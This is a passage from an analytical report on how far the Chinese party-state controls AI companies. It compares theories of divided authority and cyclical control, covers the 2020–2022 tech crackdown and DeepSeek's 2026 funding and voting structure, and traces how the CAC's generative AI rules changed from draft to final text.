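Xi has emphasised AI since 2016, but his interest has not been enough to end bargaining within the state. Wuhan was writing its own terms for driverless taxis in 2022, and in 2025 Xi scolded local governments for reckless investment. When a leader says that AI matters, every agency has a reason to interpret that goal in its own way. One can press for stronger models while another presses for Chinese chips or tighter secrecy, and all of them can quote him in support and keep arguing until he says which aim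 comes first.

Even a decision on a single case may not settle it. After Premier Wen suspended the Nu River dams, officials at every level kept arguing about them for three more years. But Wen had asked only for further study, and he lacked Xi's authority.

The objection holds for a narrow order that officials can easily check, such as an instruction to stop a share sale. Once Xi has personally given such an order, a chief executive's friends in a rival ministry can't do much to help. The objection is much less convincing for broad aims such as "lead the world in AI", because carrying them out requires other people's judgement, money and technical skill.

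### What a divided state predicts

This view predicts delay, exceptions and uneven enforcement more often than open defiance. On the five test questions, it implies the following:

1. **State money.** Public investors get seats and a hearing on long-term strategy, but founders keep control of research and hiring. A city fund and a national fund may want different things from the same company. It would count against this view if state shareholders regularly acted together and founders gave way on the running of the laboratory.
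2. **Rule-making.** Drafts change most where a ministry shares the companies' complaint, and final texts stay vague where agencies couldn't agree. Rules that kept passing unchanged over the objections of both firms and other ministries would be evidence against it.
3. **Open release.** Agencies that promote industry resist those that worry about leaks, and developers go on publishing while the argument lasts. Any licences come slowly and inconsistently. The view would be in trouble if all the leading developers stopped publishing within weeks of a signal from Beijing.
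4. **Chips.** Developers win exemptions by arguing that weaker chips would mean weaker models, and compliance varies by company and place. Prompt, uniform and expensive compliance would suggest that the divisions don't matter here.
5. **Leaving.** Firms have least room on this question, because cities have little to offer and one determined national agency may be enough to block a departure. Even so, treatment should differ from case to case, and some firms should be able to negotiate terms. If officials stopped every important departure and no other part of the state spoke up for the company, tight control would be the better explanation.

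## The case that control comes and goes

Party-state capitalism and fragmented authoritarianism both describe fairly settled arrangements. A third view is that the party-state can nearly always make a company comply, but chooses how hard to press depending on growth, confidence and threats from abroad. If so, evidence from a single year can mislead. In 2021 regulators were fining technology companies and ordering an app removed from app stores, but in early 2025 senior officials were courting the same industry.

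The main statement of this view for AI is *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Singer and Sheehan argue that two things drive policy: how leaders rate China's technology against its rivals', and how well the economy is growing. Leaders who feel behind treat technology as a source of growth and give companies more freedom, then reassert control when they feel strong.

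### Four eras

The first era ran from 2017 to early 2020. In 2017 the government published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The economy was growing at about 6.5 percent a year, but leaders thought Chinese technology lagged, so they spent heavily and regulated little. China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups jumped from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The science ministry ran AI policy, and the CAC played only a marginal role.

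Singer and Sheehan call the years from 2020 to late 2022 the "Crackdown Era". Chinese companies dominated the global market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States. With growth of 8.4 percent in 2021, leaders felt they could afford to hurt some large companies. The CAC became the dominant technology regulator and wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. (One provision told companies to "actively transmit positive energy", which was too vague for anyone to enforce.)

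OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a month earlier, and the Chinese economy grew by only 3.1 percent that year. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The CAC softened its draft rules on generative AI within three months, and the NDRC, the economic planning agency, was the second of seven signatories to the final text. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

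The fourth era began in early 2025 with DeepSeek's R1 model. Because of R1, leaders believed that Chinese developers were back at the frontier, but the economy stayed weak, and venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half year on year in the first quarter. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tighter control around DeepSeek. Officials in its home province of Zhejiang reportedly screened investors before they could meet its managers, and told recruiters not to approach its staff.

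| Years | Economy | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Strong | Behind | Loose |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong from 2021 | Level or ahead | Tight |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Weak | Behind | Looser |
| Since early 2025 | Weak | Level | Unsettled in mid-2025 |

Two variables with two values each make four combinations. Each combination occurs only once, so the eras can't show that the same conditions lead to the same policy.

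Singer and Sheehan write that 2025 was the first time since 2017 that the two variables had moved in opposite directions. But they also describe the first era as one in which the economy was strong, the technology lagged, and officials were lenient. Technological confidence alone can explain the first three eras, since control was tight only when leaders felt confident about the technology.

The growth figures also don't fit the start of the crackdown well. The economy grew by just 2.3 percent in 2020, less than in 2022, when weak growth supposedly made leaders loosen control. Perhaps leaders in 2020 were anticipating the rebound. If so, the explanation depends on expected growth, which is much harder for outsiders to measure.

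### Why the swings are so wide

Chinese regulation swings more sharply than changes of mood among top leaders can explain. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, addresses this problem in her book *High Wire* (2024) and in an earlier article, *Agility Over Stability* (2022), which attributes the swings to how information reaches those leaders. They have great power but little specialist knowledge, so they leave most decisions to agencies whose officials answer to their superiors and not to the public. While leaders are promoting an industry, no official wants to be responsible for damaging it. Companies lobby hard, and censorship dampens complaints from customers and workers, so bad news reaches the top late. For example, the online retailer JD.com accused Alibaba in 2015 of making merchants choose between rival platforms, but the antitrust regulator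 did not open an investigation until December 2020.

Once leaders take notice, the same officials go from enforcing too little to enforcing too much because their incentives reverse. Harsh action proves their loyalty and expands their agency's authority, courts rarely restrain them, and companies seldom fight back.

*High Wire* names three linked features: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Fragility is the least settled part of the theory. Zhang told The Wire China that the damage to investors' confidence had made regulators more cautious, but Yukyung Yeo's review of *High Wire* in the journal Pacific Affairs describes a loop in which lost confidence serves to justify further intervention. If both responses are possible, fragility alone is not enough to predict whether officials will hold back or intervene again.

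Zhang also differs from Singer and Sheehan on when control tightens. They link it to leaders feeling strong, whereas she thinks it happens when a problem grows too big for officials to hide from their superiors, which could occur as easily in a weak year as in a good one. She rejects the idea that the party set out to attack private business, and says regulators had strong and legitimate reasons to act in every case.

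### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Ant Group's troubles began well before Jack Ma's speech. Scandals at two opaque private financial groups, Anbang and Tomorrow, had alarmed the central bank, and by 2018 it was drafting stricter rules for companies like Ant. It worried that Ant was lending banks' money to consumers while carrying little of the risk. In July 2020 the company dropped "Financial" from its name, and it presented itself to investors as a technology business, which earned it a much higher valuation. Zhang puts that valuation at $320 billion, more than JPMorgan's.

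Ma's public attack on financial regulation that October gave officials a reason to raise the matter with the top leadership. On 2 November, regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would require lenders such as Ant to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Officials stopped Ant's listing 48 hours before its planned debut. In December the Politburo, a small body of senior party leaders, called for stronger antitrust regulation and an end to the "excessive expansion of capital", and agencies across the government joined the effort.

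The antitrust regulator investigated Alibaba for the practice that JD.com had complained about five years earlier. Cases of this size could take years, but this one took four months. The regulator fined Alibaba almost $2.8 billion, and Alibaba thanked it. Four ministries then summoned 34 technology firms and gave them a month to correct similar conduct, and all of them publicly promised to do so. The government also wrecked for-profit tutoring, an industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

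The ride-hailing company Didi came closest to defiance. The CAC had reportedly urged it to carry out a thorough cybersecurity review before selling shares in New York, which looks like window guidance. Didi listed anyway at the end of June 2021. Two days later the CAC announced an investigation, then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. By the end of the year Didi had said it would leave the New York exchange, and it could not sign up new users again until January 2023.

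Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com lost about $1.1 trillion in market value between the halting of Ant's $37 billion listing and July 2023. Their shares fell by 40 to 71 percent, according to Inquirer's *Beijing’s regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023). Pandemic lockdowns and a property slump hit the same companies in those years, so the total, often quoted as the cost of the crackdown, probably overstates it. Technology shares in Hong Kong also kept rising until February 2021, three months after officials stopped Ant's listing, as Bloomberg's *Why China Tech Isn’t Rebounding After Government Crackdown Ended* (2024) shows.

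Ant's own loss is easier to connect to the regulators, who had forced it to restructure. Murdoch and Zhu (2023) reported in *Alibaba and Tencent buoyed by hope of end to tech crackdown* that in July 2023 Ant offered to buy back shares at a valuation 75 percent below that of its abandoned listing.

Officials retreated in stages. They began licensing Tencent's video games again in 2022 after a long freeze. In July 2023 the central bank closed Ant's case with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan, about $984 million. *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine* (Chen and Liu, 2023) reports that Ant had earned more than that in a single quarter. Days later China's highest decision-making bodies published a plan to revive the private sector. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma. By March senior officials were praising online platforms as a source of jobs and spending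 during the trade war with the United States, the South China Morning Post reported.

The retreat was incomplete. Ma had given up control of Ant and kept about 6.2 percent of the votes. Large technology companies still need a data-security review before they list abroad. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, described the outcome for financial technology as "the permanent installation of a much higher regulatory barrier". The crackdown also produced the CAC's register of recommendation algorithms, which the agency later adapted for generative AI. Each tight period therefore leaves officials with powers they can use in the next one, so control does not fully return to its earlier level.

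### One episode, three readings

People who think control is tight can point, as Blanchette does, to how quickly companies and their founders gave way. Officials made an example of one founder, and others, including ByteDance's Zhang Yiming, stepped back from active roles at their companies. On this reading, officials gave up no control when they later eased off, because the companies had already done what officials wanted.

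There is more evidence of a divided state in the years before 2020. Ant exploited gaps between agencies, and antitrust officials left Alibaba alone. Didi apparently took the CAC's warning for one agency's opinion. Even during the crackdown, officials had limited influence over what companies made. The Diplomat observed in 2021 that many companies in a government-sponsored AI alliance specialised in business software with good sales prospects, although the government had set targets for other products, such as service robots.

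On the third view, the other two are both right, but about different years. The best evidence is the retreat, when games, ride-hailing and finance all got relief within about a year, just as the economy was struggling. If officials had relaxed only as each company corrected its faults, relief should have come at different times for different industries. The shared timing suggests a common cause in Beijing.

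Alibaba's behaviour also suggests that control comes and goes. In November 2023 it backed away from a plan to split into six businesses, although a split would have served Beijing's aim of reducing its power. Nine months later the antitrust regulator said Alibaba had ended its alleged monopolistic behaviour. It's hard to imagine either event in 2021. But this is only one case, and outsiders don't know how much officials wanted the split.

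### What the theory forecast

Any history of regulation has stricter and laxer periods, and a writer who knows the outcome can always find a reason for each. Comparing what these authors expected with what happened in 2026 is a fairer test of the claim that control comes and goes.

Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, gave reasons to expect leniency. The economy was weak, rivalry with the United States was intense, and AI had not yet caused harm serious enough to threaten stability. She told The Wire China that regulators were highly unlikely to act very aggressively against large AI companies. But in Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* she also warned that lax rules could lead to a regulatory crisis later. Neither statement gives a date or a sign to watch for, so together they are consistent with almost any outcome.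 Yeo also leaves open when a swing might come, and calls identifying its conditions a question for future research.

Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025 that a better economy might make China's leaders more willing to impose controls, and that there were early hints of tightening. They made this forecast cautiously, saying that Beijing's moves had become harder than ever to predict.

Then 2026 brought a good deal of tightening:

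- In April the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate human companions, which the University of Cologne calls the first national regulation of its kind.
- The authorities restricted travel by leading AI researchers.
- The start-up Manus had to unwind its sale to the American company Meta.
- CAC officials reportedly questioned executives at DeepSeek and Moonshot in September.
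- In October MOFCOM proposed export licences for some AI technologies.

Singer and Sheehan correctly predicted that control would tighten, but the economic recovery they set as a condition looks doubtful. In March, an opinion article from Caixin Global (2026) was still discussing how China could save its economy from ruinous competition among technology companies. If leaders tightened control without a recovery, confidence matters more than growth, as the first three eras also suggest.

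Threat is an equally good explanation. Apart from the rules on companions, the measures of 2026 mostly concern things leaving China: researchers, a company, technology and possibly sensitive data. The crackdown of 2020 was mainly about market power, financial risk and information at home. During the same months of 2026, the state was putting money into DeepSeek. Zhang and her co-author Alex Yang now compare the state to a platform company that grows, governs and guards its markets. On Sinica's mid-2026 podcast *The Platform State*, they discussed why Beijing still regulated generative AI lightly while guarding the industry against foreign rivals and buyers. Control can therefore loosen in one respect while tightening in another, which a single scale from loose to tight can't describe.

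Zhang's point about late information may fit the September visits well, since the allegation behind them came from Anthropic, not a Chinese regulator. If regulators knew about the alleged leaks and kept quiet, or never found out, this was the kind of delay she describes. Her forecast of leniency has held up better for what developers do inside China than for what crosses the border.

### What changing control predicts

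This view makes distinctive predictions about timing. A company that makes the same request in different years should get different answers, and companies with quite different owners should see a change at about the same time.

If control comes and goes, state investors should stay quiet while Beijing wants growth and start using their shareholder rights once leaders become worried or confident. A founder who accepts public money during a quiet period may therefore find out only later how much control they gave up. The theory would add nothing here if a state shareholder's influence depended only on the contract.

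If control comes and goes, draft rules should soften when leaders think China is behind, as they did in 2023, and stay intact despite objections when leaders feel strong. Enforcement should change more than the written rules, since officials can ignore a rule for years and then apply it everywhere in a month.

The state should be least likely to restrict open release of models while Chinese developers are catching up, because openness wins them users and the state gives up little. As the models improve, the state has more to lose by letting developers give them away. Evidence that Beijing's policy on releases stayed the same whether Chinese models led or lagged would count against this view.

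If control comes and goes, pressure to use Chinese chips should rise when leaders believe the chips are good enough or fear that foreign supplies will stop. It should ease after evidence that developers are falling behind, with exemptions going to many companies at once. A steady rise in the use of Chinese chips through good years and bad would instead suggest a fixed long-term plan.

Leaving should be hardest when leaders regard AI as both a national success and a target for foreign rivals, and easier when China badly needs foreign capital. But China kept its review of overseas listings after the crackdown that produced it ended, so travel limits and vetoes on sales may also remain after the political mood changes. If restrictions on all five matters stay as they are even when China's economy slumps or American developers pull far ahead, the tightening of 2026 was not part of a cycle.

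## Whether state money buys a say in company decisions

Liang Wenfeng turned investors away for DeepSeek's first three years. He thought outsiders would interfere with strategy and push the company into early sales and a stock-market listing, according to *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026), an article from the Chinese venture-capital news site 投资界. He could refuse them because his hedge fund funded the company. By 2026 DeepSeek needed more computing capacity and better pay for its staff, and it raised about $23 billion in two rounds, in June and October. Because Liang wanted money without interference while a government fund wanted a leading part, DeepSeek is the best available test of whether public money buys influence.

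### The June round

The June round raised 51 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which Liang supplied 20 billion. According to HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權*, Tencent put in 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, while JD.com, the games company NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital put in 3 billion each.

These outside companies all invested in DeepSeek through a limited partnership instead of becoming direct shareholders. In a limited partnership, one partner makes the decisions and the others contribute capital and share the profits. Liang manages the partnership, which owns part of DeepSeek, so he casts its votes. The investors got financial information and priority in later funding rounds, but they have no votes and can't sell for five years. DeepSeek also checked who was behind each investing fund.

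The National AI fund got different terms. It invested about 1 billion yuan (some $150 million) directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time. It had wanted a bigger role, and Mint reports that it at one point planned to lead the round.

Early reports misidentified the lead investor. In May, Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, named the "Big Fund", the state's semiconductor investment fund. A month later, Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that the largest backer was Liang. The early reports confused the Big Fund with the National AI fund, which is an easy mistake because the two are related. The Big Fund's third phase is one of the National AI fund's two parents, according to CIW's newsletter analysis, *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside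 vote*. The May reports are still in circulation, although the deal they describe didn't happen.

No one involved has publicly explained why the National AI fund got such a small stake. Liang may have refused to let it lead, or the fund may have accepted a smaller holding in return for better terms. A person who followed the deal told 投资界 that many state institutions and insurers couldn't invest at all. But Liang may not have chosen the investors alone. Singer and Sheehan noted that officials in Zhejiang had reportedly been screening DeepSeek's potential investors since early 2025.

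### The October round

In October DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $16 billion, from some 30 investors at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* first reported the deal and described some of the investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*, which summarizes that reporting, says state-backed investors supplied 27 percent of the money, compared with 2 percent in June.

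The company registry roughly supports the reported 27 percent. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists each investor's share of the partnership that took in the October money. The investment arms of China Mobile and the broker CITIC Securities hold 7.65 percent each. A fund linked to the insurer China Life holds 4.78 percent, China Telecom 2.87 percent, and two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC 1.91 percent between them. These shares total 24.9 percent, or 26.5 percent with a fund linked to the partly state-owned chipmaker SMIC. The small gap between these totals and the reported figure depends on which companies one counts as part of the state.

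The October investors, including the state-owned ones, received no votes for their money. They entered a second partnership set up on the same principle as the June one, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) on Hangzhou's city news site. A company that Liang controls manages both partnerships. It contributed 0.0001 percent of the October partnership's total, according to *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (智东西, 2026).

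State-linked investors put in about 28 billion yuan in October without getting a vote, while the National AI fund got one in June for about 1 billion yuan. The amount invested therefore doesn't explain why the fund got a vote.

The jump from 2 to 27 percent could have happened without any growth in state influence, because the October round was twice as large and state institutions that had missed the June round were still waiting to invest. DeepSeek could also still choose its investors. Some investors asked for better terms and were told the terms were not negotiable, 杨 reports, and DeepSeek rejected one backer whom several investment firms had been courting. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure, and DeepSeek evidently didn't change the structure to accommodate it.

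### Liang's share and his votes

Reports often confuse Liang's economic interest in DeepSeek with his share of the votes. In April, before any outsider invested, he had 84.29 percent of the economic interest and all the votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. His economic interest was 81.65 percent after June and fell to about 67.4 percent with the October round, according to 聯合早報's *DeepSeek梁文鋒身家飆至550億美元 成世界最富有AI模型創造者*.

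The October fall is simple dilution. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum on which Chinese companies calculate ownership, rose from 16.447 million yuan to 19.919 million, as IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* reports. If Liang bought nothing and sold nothing, then

81.65% × (16.447 ÷ 19.919) = 67.42%

which matches the published figure.

The National AI fund's investment of about 1 billion yuan bought roughly 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, if it paid the same price as another recent investor. A luggage maker disclosed in a stock-exchange filing that a fund it had backed paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent, which values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

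| | Liang's economic interest | Votes Liang appears to control | National AI fund's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, before outside money | 84.29% | 100% | None |
| After the June round | 81.65% | About 99.7% | About 0.28% |
| After the October round | 67.42% | More than 99% | About 0.23%, if it bought no more |

The voting figures assume that Liang casts the votes of every partnership that holds DeepSeek shares. They also leave out a 0.16 percent stake in the company that was issued in the October round. DeepSeek issued 3,471,211 yuan of new registered capital in that round, and the investors' partnership took 3,438,974. The remaining 32,237 yuan was worth about 1 billion yuan at the October valuation, and published accounts of the round don't identify who bought it. Liang probably didn't, since his interest fell by the full amount expected from dilution. A second purchase by the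 National AI fund would be consistent with its direct investment of about the same amount in June.

### What a small stake can block

Under China's Company Law, as in force since July 2024, a limited company like DeepSeek needs more than half of its shareholders' votes for an ordinary decision. It needs two thirds to change its articles of association (its basic rulebook), raise or cut its capital, merge, split, dissolve or change its legal form. A shareholder therefore needs more than a third of the votes to block one of those bigger decisions. The National AI fund has less than a hundredth of that. It can't even call a special shareholders' meeting by itself, which takes a tenth of the votes.

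The "super-control rights" that Lin and Milhaupt describe wouldn't change much here. Even if these rights let the fund propose a director, Liang could vote the candidate down.

The law gives a small direct shareholder some rights that a majority can't vote away. The fund can read DeepSeek's articles, the minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports, and can ask to inspect the accounts. When the company issues new capital, the fund may buy a portion of it in proportion to its holding, unless every shareholder has agreed otherwise. Tencent and China Mobile don't have these rights at DeepSeek because they own parts of a partnership rather than shares in the company.

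Access to information may be the most valuable part of the package. Officials would learn about DeepSeek's spending, contracts and plans from minutes and accounts, though probably not much about how a model works.

A company can change these default rules. Its articles of association can give shareholders votes out of proportion to their stakes, and a separate agreement can require one investor's consent for particular decisions. State shareholders got a board seat with 1 percent of a ByteDance unit and with 15 percent of iFlytek, so the contract can matter much more than the size of the stake.

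### Moonshot and the wider pattern

Few founders could demand Liang's terms. He had his own fortune, a famous company and a record of turning down investors. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, lacks that independence from investors, and CIW notes that several earlier funding rounds had already diluted his stake.

Moonshot's state-backed shareholders include China Mobile, the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund and a fund under the Shanghai Guosheng Group, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily. The article calls them part of a "national team" backing a few AI companies. But the venture arm of the delivery company Meituan led the funding round they joined, and two of the state funds belong to different cities, Beijing and Shanghai. Beijing's city government presumably wants Moonshot's jobs and taxes to stay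 there, while Shanghai's might like a laboratory of its own. Either city's ability to act on these interests depends on its fund's shareholder rights, which Moonshot hasn't published.

China Mobile could influence Moonshot without special shareholder rights. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told China Daily that a partnership could put Moonshot's AI agents into telephone services with hundreds of millions of users and give the company steadier access to computing power. If Moonshot came to depend on that arrangement, China Mobile could threaten to end it. Any large business partner has similar leverage, but the managers of a state-owned partner answer to the party.

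State investment in Chinese AI has become more common. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data reported by Lazarus. Some of the increase comes from the industry's growth, since it was much smaller before 2018. The count also ignores how much of the money in each deal came from the state, so DeepSeek's June round would count as one government-linked deal even though the state supplied only 2 percent of the money.

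Chinese AI companies raised $23.3 billion in 2021 but only about $10 billion to $11 billion a year from 2024, so money from other sources was scarce as government-linked investors joined more deals. In April 2026, Beijing also began requiring some developers to get clearance for American capital. A founder with fewer alternatives has less bargaining power with a state fund. DeepSeek avoided this problem because investors were competing to fund it. Its two rounds raised about twice as much as the whole sector had been raising in a year.

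### Do firms want the state as an investor?

If a state investor brought only money and useful connections, good companies should welcome one. Colonnelli, Li and Liu tested this in *Investing with the Government*, the field experiment that CSIS cites. Most of the "firms" in it were private-equity and venture-capital managers, who raise money from investors and put it into growing businesses, rather than companies like DeepSeek.

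The researchers worked with a leading service provider in that industry and surveyed both the managers and the investors who supply their capital. Together the respondents handled nearly $1 trillion. Each rated profiles of imaginary partners. The researchers randomly varied the partners' characteristics, including government ties, so any consistent difference in ratings between partners with and without ties has to come from the ties themselves and not from, say, government investors being larger. The respondents also knew that the researchers would use their answers to match them with real partners, so a manager who overrated government investors out of politeness would risk being introduced to some.

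Among private managers, the best performers disliked government ties most, while government-owned firms showed no such aversion. Further results suggested that the main reason was political interference in decisions. Connections evidently had some value, but for most private managers the expected interference outweighed it.

These are expectations from 2019, and the experiment doesn't show how often state investors actually interfere. Still, the results fit DeepSeek's behaviour surprisingly well. Liang, who was in the strongest position of any Chinese AI founder and openly worried about interference, put nearly all his outside investors in a structure where they couldn't vote. The results also suggest that one shouldn't generalise from him, since a weaker company may dislike state money just as much and take it anyway.

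### A foothold, or capital on the founder's terms?

CIW claims that the National AI fund's vote gives Beijing direct governance over DeepSeek's model plans, licensing and foreign deals. It cites no contract clause to support this, and the fund's 0.28 percent of the votes wouldn't give Beijing that control.

The deal's terms offer a better argument that the stake is a foothold. Liang imposed strict terms on some of China's richest companies and exempted only the central government's fund. He didn't need the fund's 1 billion yuan, since he was turning away would-be investors. So he probably got something else from the deal, or feared what would happen if he refused. A state shareholder might protect DeepSeek from hostile officials, but if Liang needs that protection, he is hardly independent of the state.

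The fund may have had to invest directly. At least one state investor had a rule against entering DeepSeek's partnership in October, and the fund could have had a similar one. Such a rule would explain the direct stake and the ordinary votes that come with it, but not why the fund also avoided the five-year lock-up.

But the October investment is hard to explain if the June stake was the start of a larger plan. State-owned companies invested 28 times as much as the National AI fund had, yet accepted units without votes. MOFCOM proposed licences for exporting AI technology that same month, so Beijing was not relaxed about the industry. If it was determined to gain a say through share ownership, it had an excellent opportunity and apparently didn't use it. That counts against the claim that even a small public stake buys influence over strategy, at least for a company that can choose its investors.

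It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a dispute. Nobody has reported a case in which Liang and a state investor wanted different things after the money arrived. The state's investors have had little to complain about. DeepSeek has been helping Huawei and other Chinese chip companies improve their products, and Mint reports that Liang promised investors he would keep developing open-source technology, which Beijing also favours.

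The planned listing could weaken Liang's control more than either funding round did. The other owners hold a combined 32.6 percent of DeepSeek, so even if votes followed ownership and they all voted together, they would fall just short of the third needed to block a major decision. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10 percent of the enlarged company, Liang's interest would fall to 60.7 percent, and the other owners' combined stake would be large enough to block him if votes followed ownership. Liang would still control the partnerships' votes while they lasted, but the June investors' lock-up ends in 2031, and the partnerships might then hand shares directly to their members. The state-linked October investors would own roughly 4 percent of the listed company, so they could help other owners block a decision but couldn't block one by themselves.

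DeepSeek also needs official approval to list in Shanghai, which gives regulators leverage now. It has hired CITIC Securities to prepare the application, according to 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), and an arm of the state-backed broker invested in DeepSeek in October. Liang reportedly wants the listing to offer researchers better share awards and stop rivals from poaching them. If so, a delay would make it harder for him to keep researchers, which losing a shareholder vote to the National AI fund could not do.

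### The documents that would settle it

DeepSeek filed articles of association with the registry on 24 November, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*, which doesn't report what they contain. The articles would show whether voting rights are proportional to ownership and whether any decision needs the National AI fund's consent. A veto over selling DeepSeek to foreigners would add little to the powers the state already has, but a veto over research budgets, chip purchases or model releases would give the fund a part in running the laboratory.

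The partnership agreements would show whether investors can ever replace Liang's company as manager, and what they receive when the partnerships end. The list of directors is easier to check, and reports on the November registry changes name many new investors but no new director from the fund. A director with one vote couldn't overrule Liang either, but would hear about decisions before he made them.

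DeepSeek's listing prospectus should contain most of this information. It would have to identify who controls the company, describe the directors and major shareholders, and disclose important dealings with them. It should also show whether China Mobile or another state-owned investor has become a major customer or supplier of computing power. In late November, DeepSeek still planned to start the listing process before the end of 2026.

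## Who shapes the rules, and how firms respond to them

DeepSeek's shareholders can't overrule Liang Wenfeng, but a regulator can without owning any shares. Rule-making is also better documented than investment. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI and invited comments, and in July it issued the final version with six other agencies. Comparing the two texts shows what developers gained in those three months, but it is harder to establish whether they gained it through their own efforts.

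### From draft to final text

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the draft for Stanford University. An archive of AI laws holds an English version of the final text, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). These are the main differences:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
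|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products, and serving the public | Serving the public; research and internal use are exempt |
| Training data | Developers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Promptly stop and remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities; no deadline |
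| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension; no fine |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Ban removed |
| Political content | Output must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | Providers and users must uphold them |

The new training-data clause helped developers most, because the draft required a result that nobody could guarantee. If a training set held ten million documents, each with only a one-in-a-million chance of containing a falsehood, the chance that the whole set was free of falsehoods would be about 1 in 22,000. The final text requires only effort, which Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe as a shift from judging outcomes to judging conduct.

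The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. In the English translation, the draft covers research as well as public services, but the Chinese sentence can also mean that the rules apply only to those who develop or use such products to serve the public. Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI*, a law-firm blog post written before comments closed, read it that way. If that reading is right, regulators only clarified in July what they had meant in April. The explicit exemption still helped laboratories, which could now train and test unreleased models without wondering whether they were breaking the rules.

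Developers no longer faced a three-month deadline for retraining, but they gained a duty to report illegal output and lawbreaking users to the authorities. The original fine was trivial, at most about $14,000. Regulators could still suspend a service, which a company like Baidu would fear far more, and the penalties in China's cybersecurity and data laws still applied.

The regulators conceded nothing on political content. The final rules also ban material that harms "the nation's image", which the draft had not mentioned.

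The tight-control view predicts roughly this outcome, in which companies win concessions on cost and detail while leaders keep control of what they regard as a security matter. But the divided-state view predicts much the same outcome if some ministry shared the companies' complaints about cost and none wanted looser censorship.

### Who wanted the changes

The final rules were among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history, according to *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a 2023 commentary from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Chinese AI experts had publicly called for major changes to the training-data clause. In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan describe scholars holding roundtables and publishing articles that proposed specific amendments. They also report that large technology companies "quietly lobbied" for similar changes, and single out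 Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot chatbot a month before the draft appeared.

Sun and Zeng name Baidu and five other companies, along with research institutes tied to the industry ministry, among those who gave feedback. They say only that several changes "appear attributable" to this feedback.

The evidence of influence is therefore strongest for the training-data clause, where experts publicly asked for a specific change and got it. Baidu reportedly wanted similar changes, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs. None of these accounts names a person or company that got the retraining deadline or the fine removed. Their evidence of influence is mostly that the final text resembled what critics had asked for.

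Other agencies could have produced the same resemblance. The NDRC, whose job is economic growth, signed the final text directly after the CAC. It had signed neither of the CAC's two previous AI regulations. Additional signatures alone mean little, because the CAC had also drafted those regulations by itself and issued them jointly with other agencies. MERICS gives China's AI rivalry with the United States as a further reason for the retreat. That rivalry alone might have led officials to soften the draft, even if they had never spoken to Baidu.

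The CAC may also have expected to rewrite the draft. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls it a "makeshift effort" to assert control while companies were rushing into the market. If officials issued a rough text that they planned to correct, the changes between the draft and the final version exaggerate everyone's influence. A proper measure would compare the final text with the one regulators would have issued if companies had said nothing, which nobody can observe.

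### Two kinds of consultation

Consultation changes a policy when officials would have done something different without it. Officials can also consult after they have decided, to find unworkable clauses, gather technical knowledge or warn companies of what is coming. Companies may get a better-drafted rule in either case, so readers can't tell from an improved text which kind of consultation took place.

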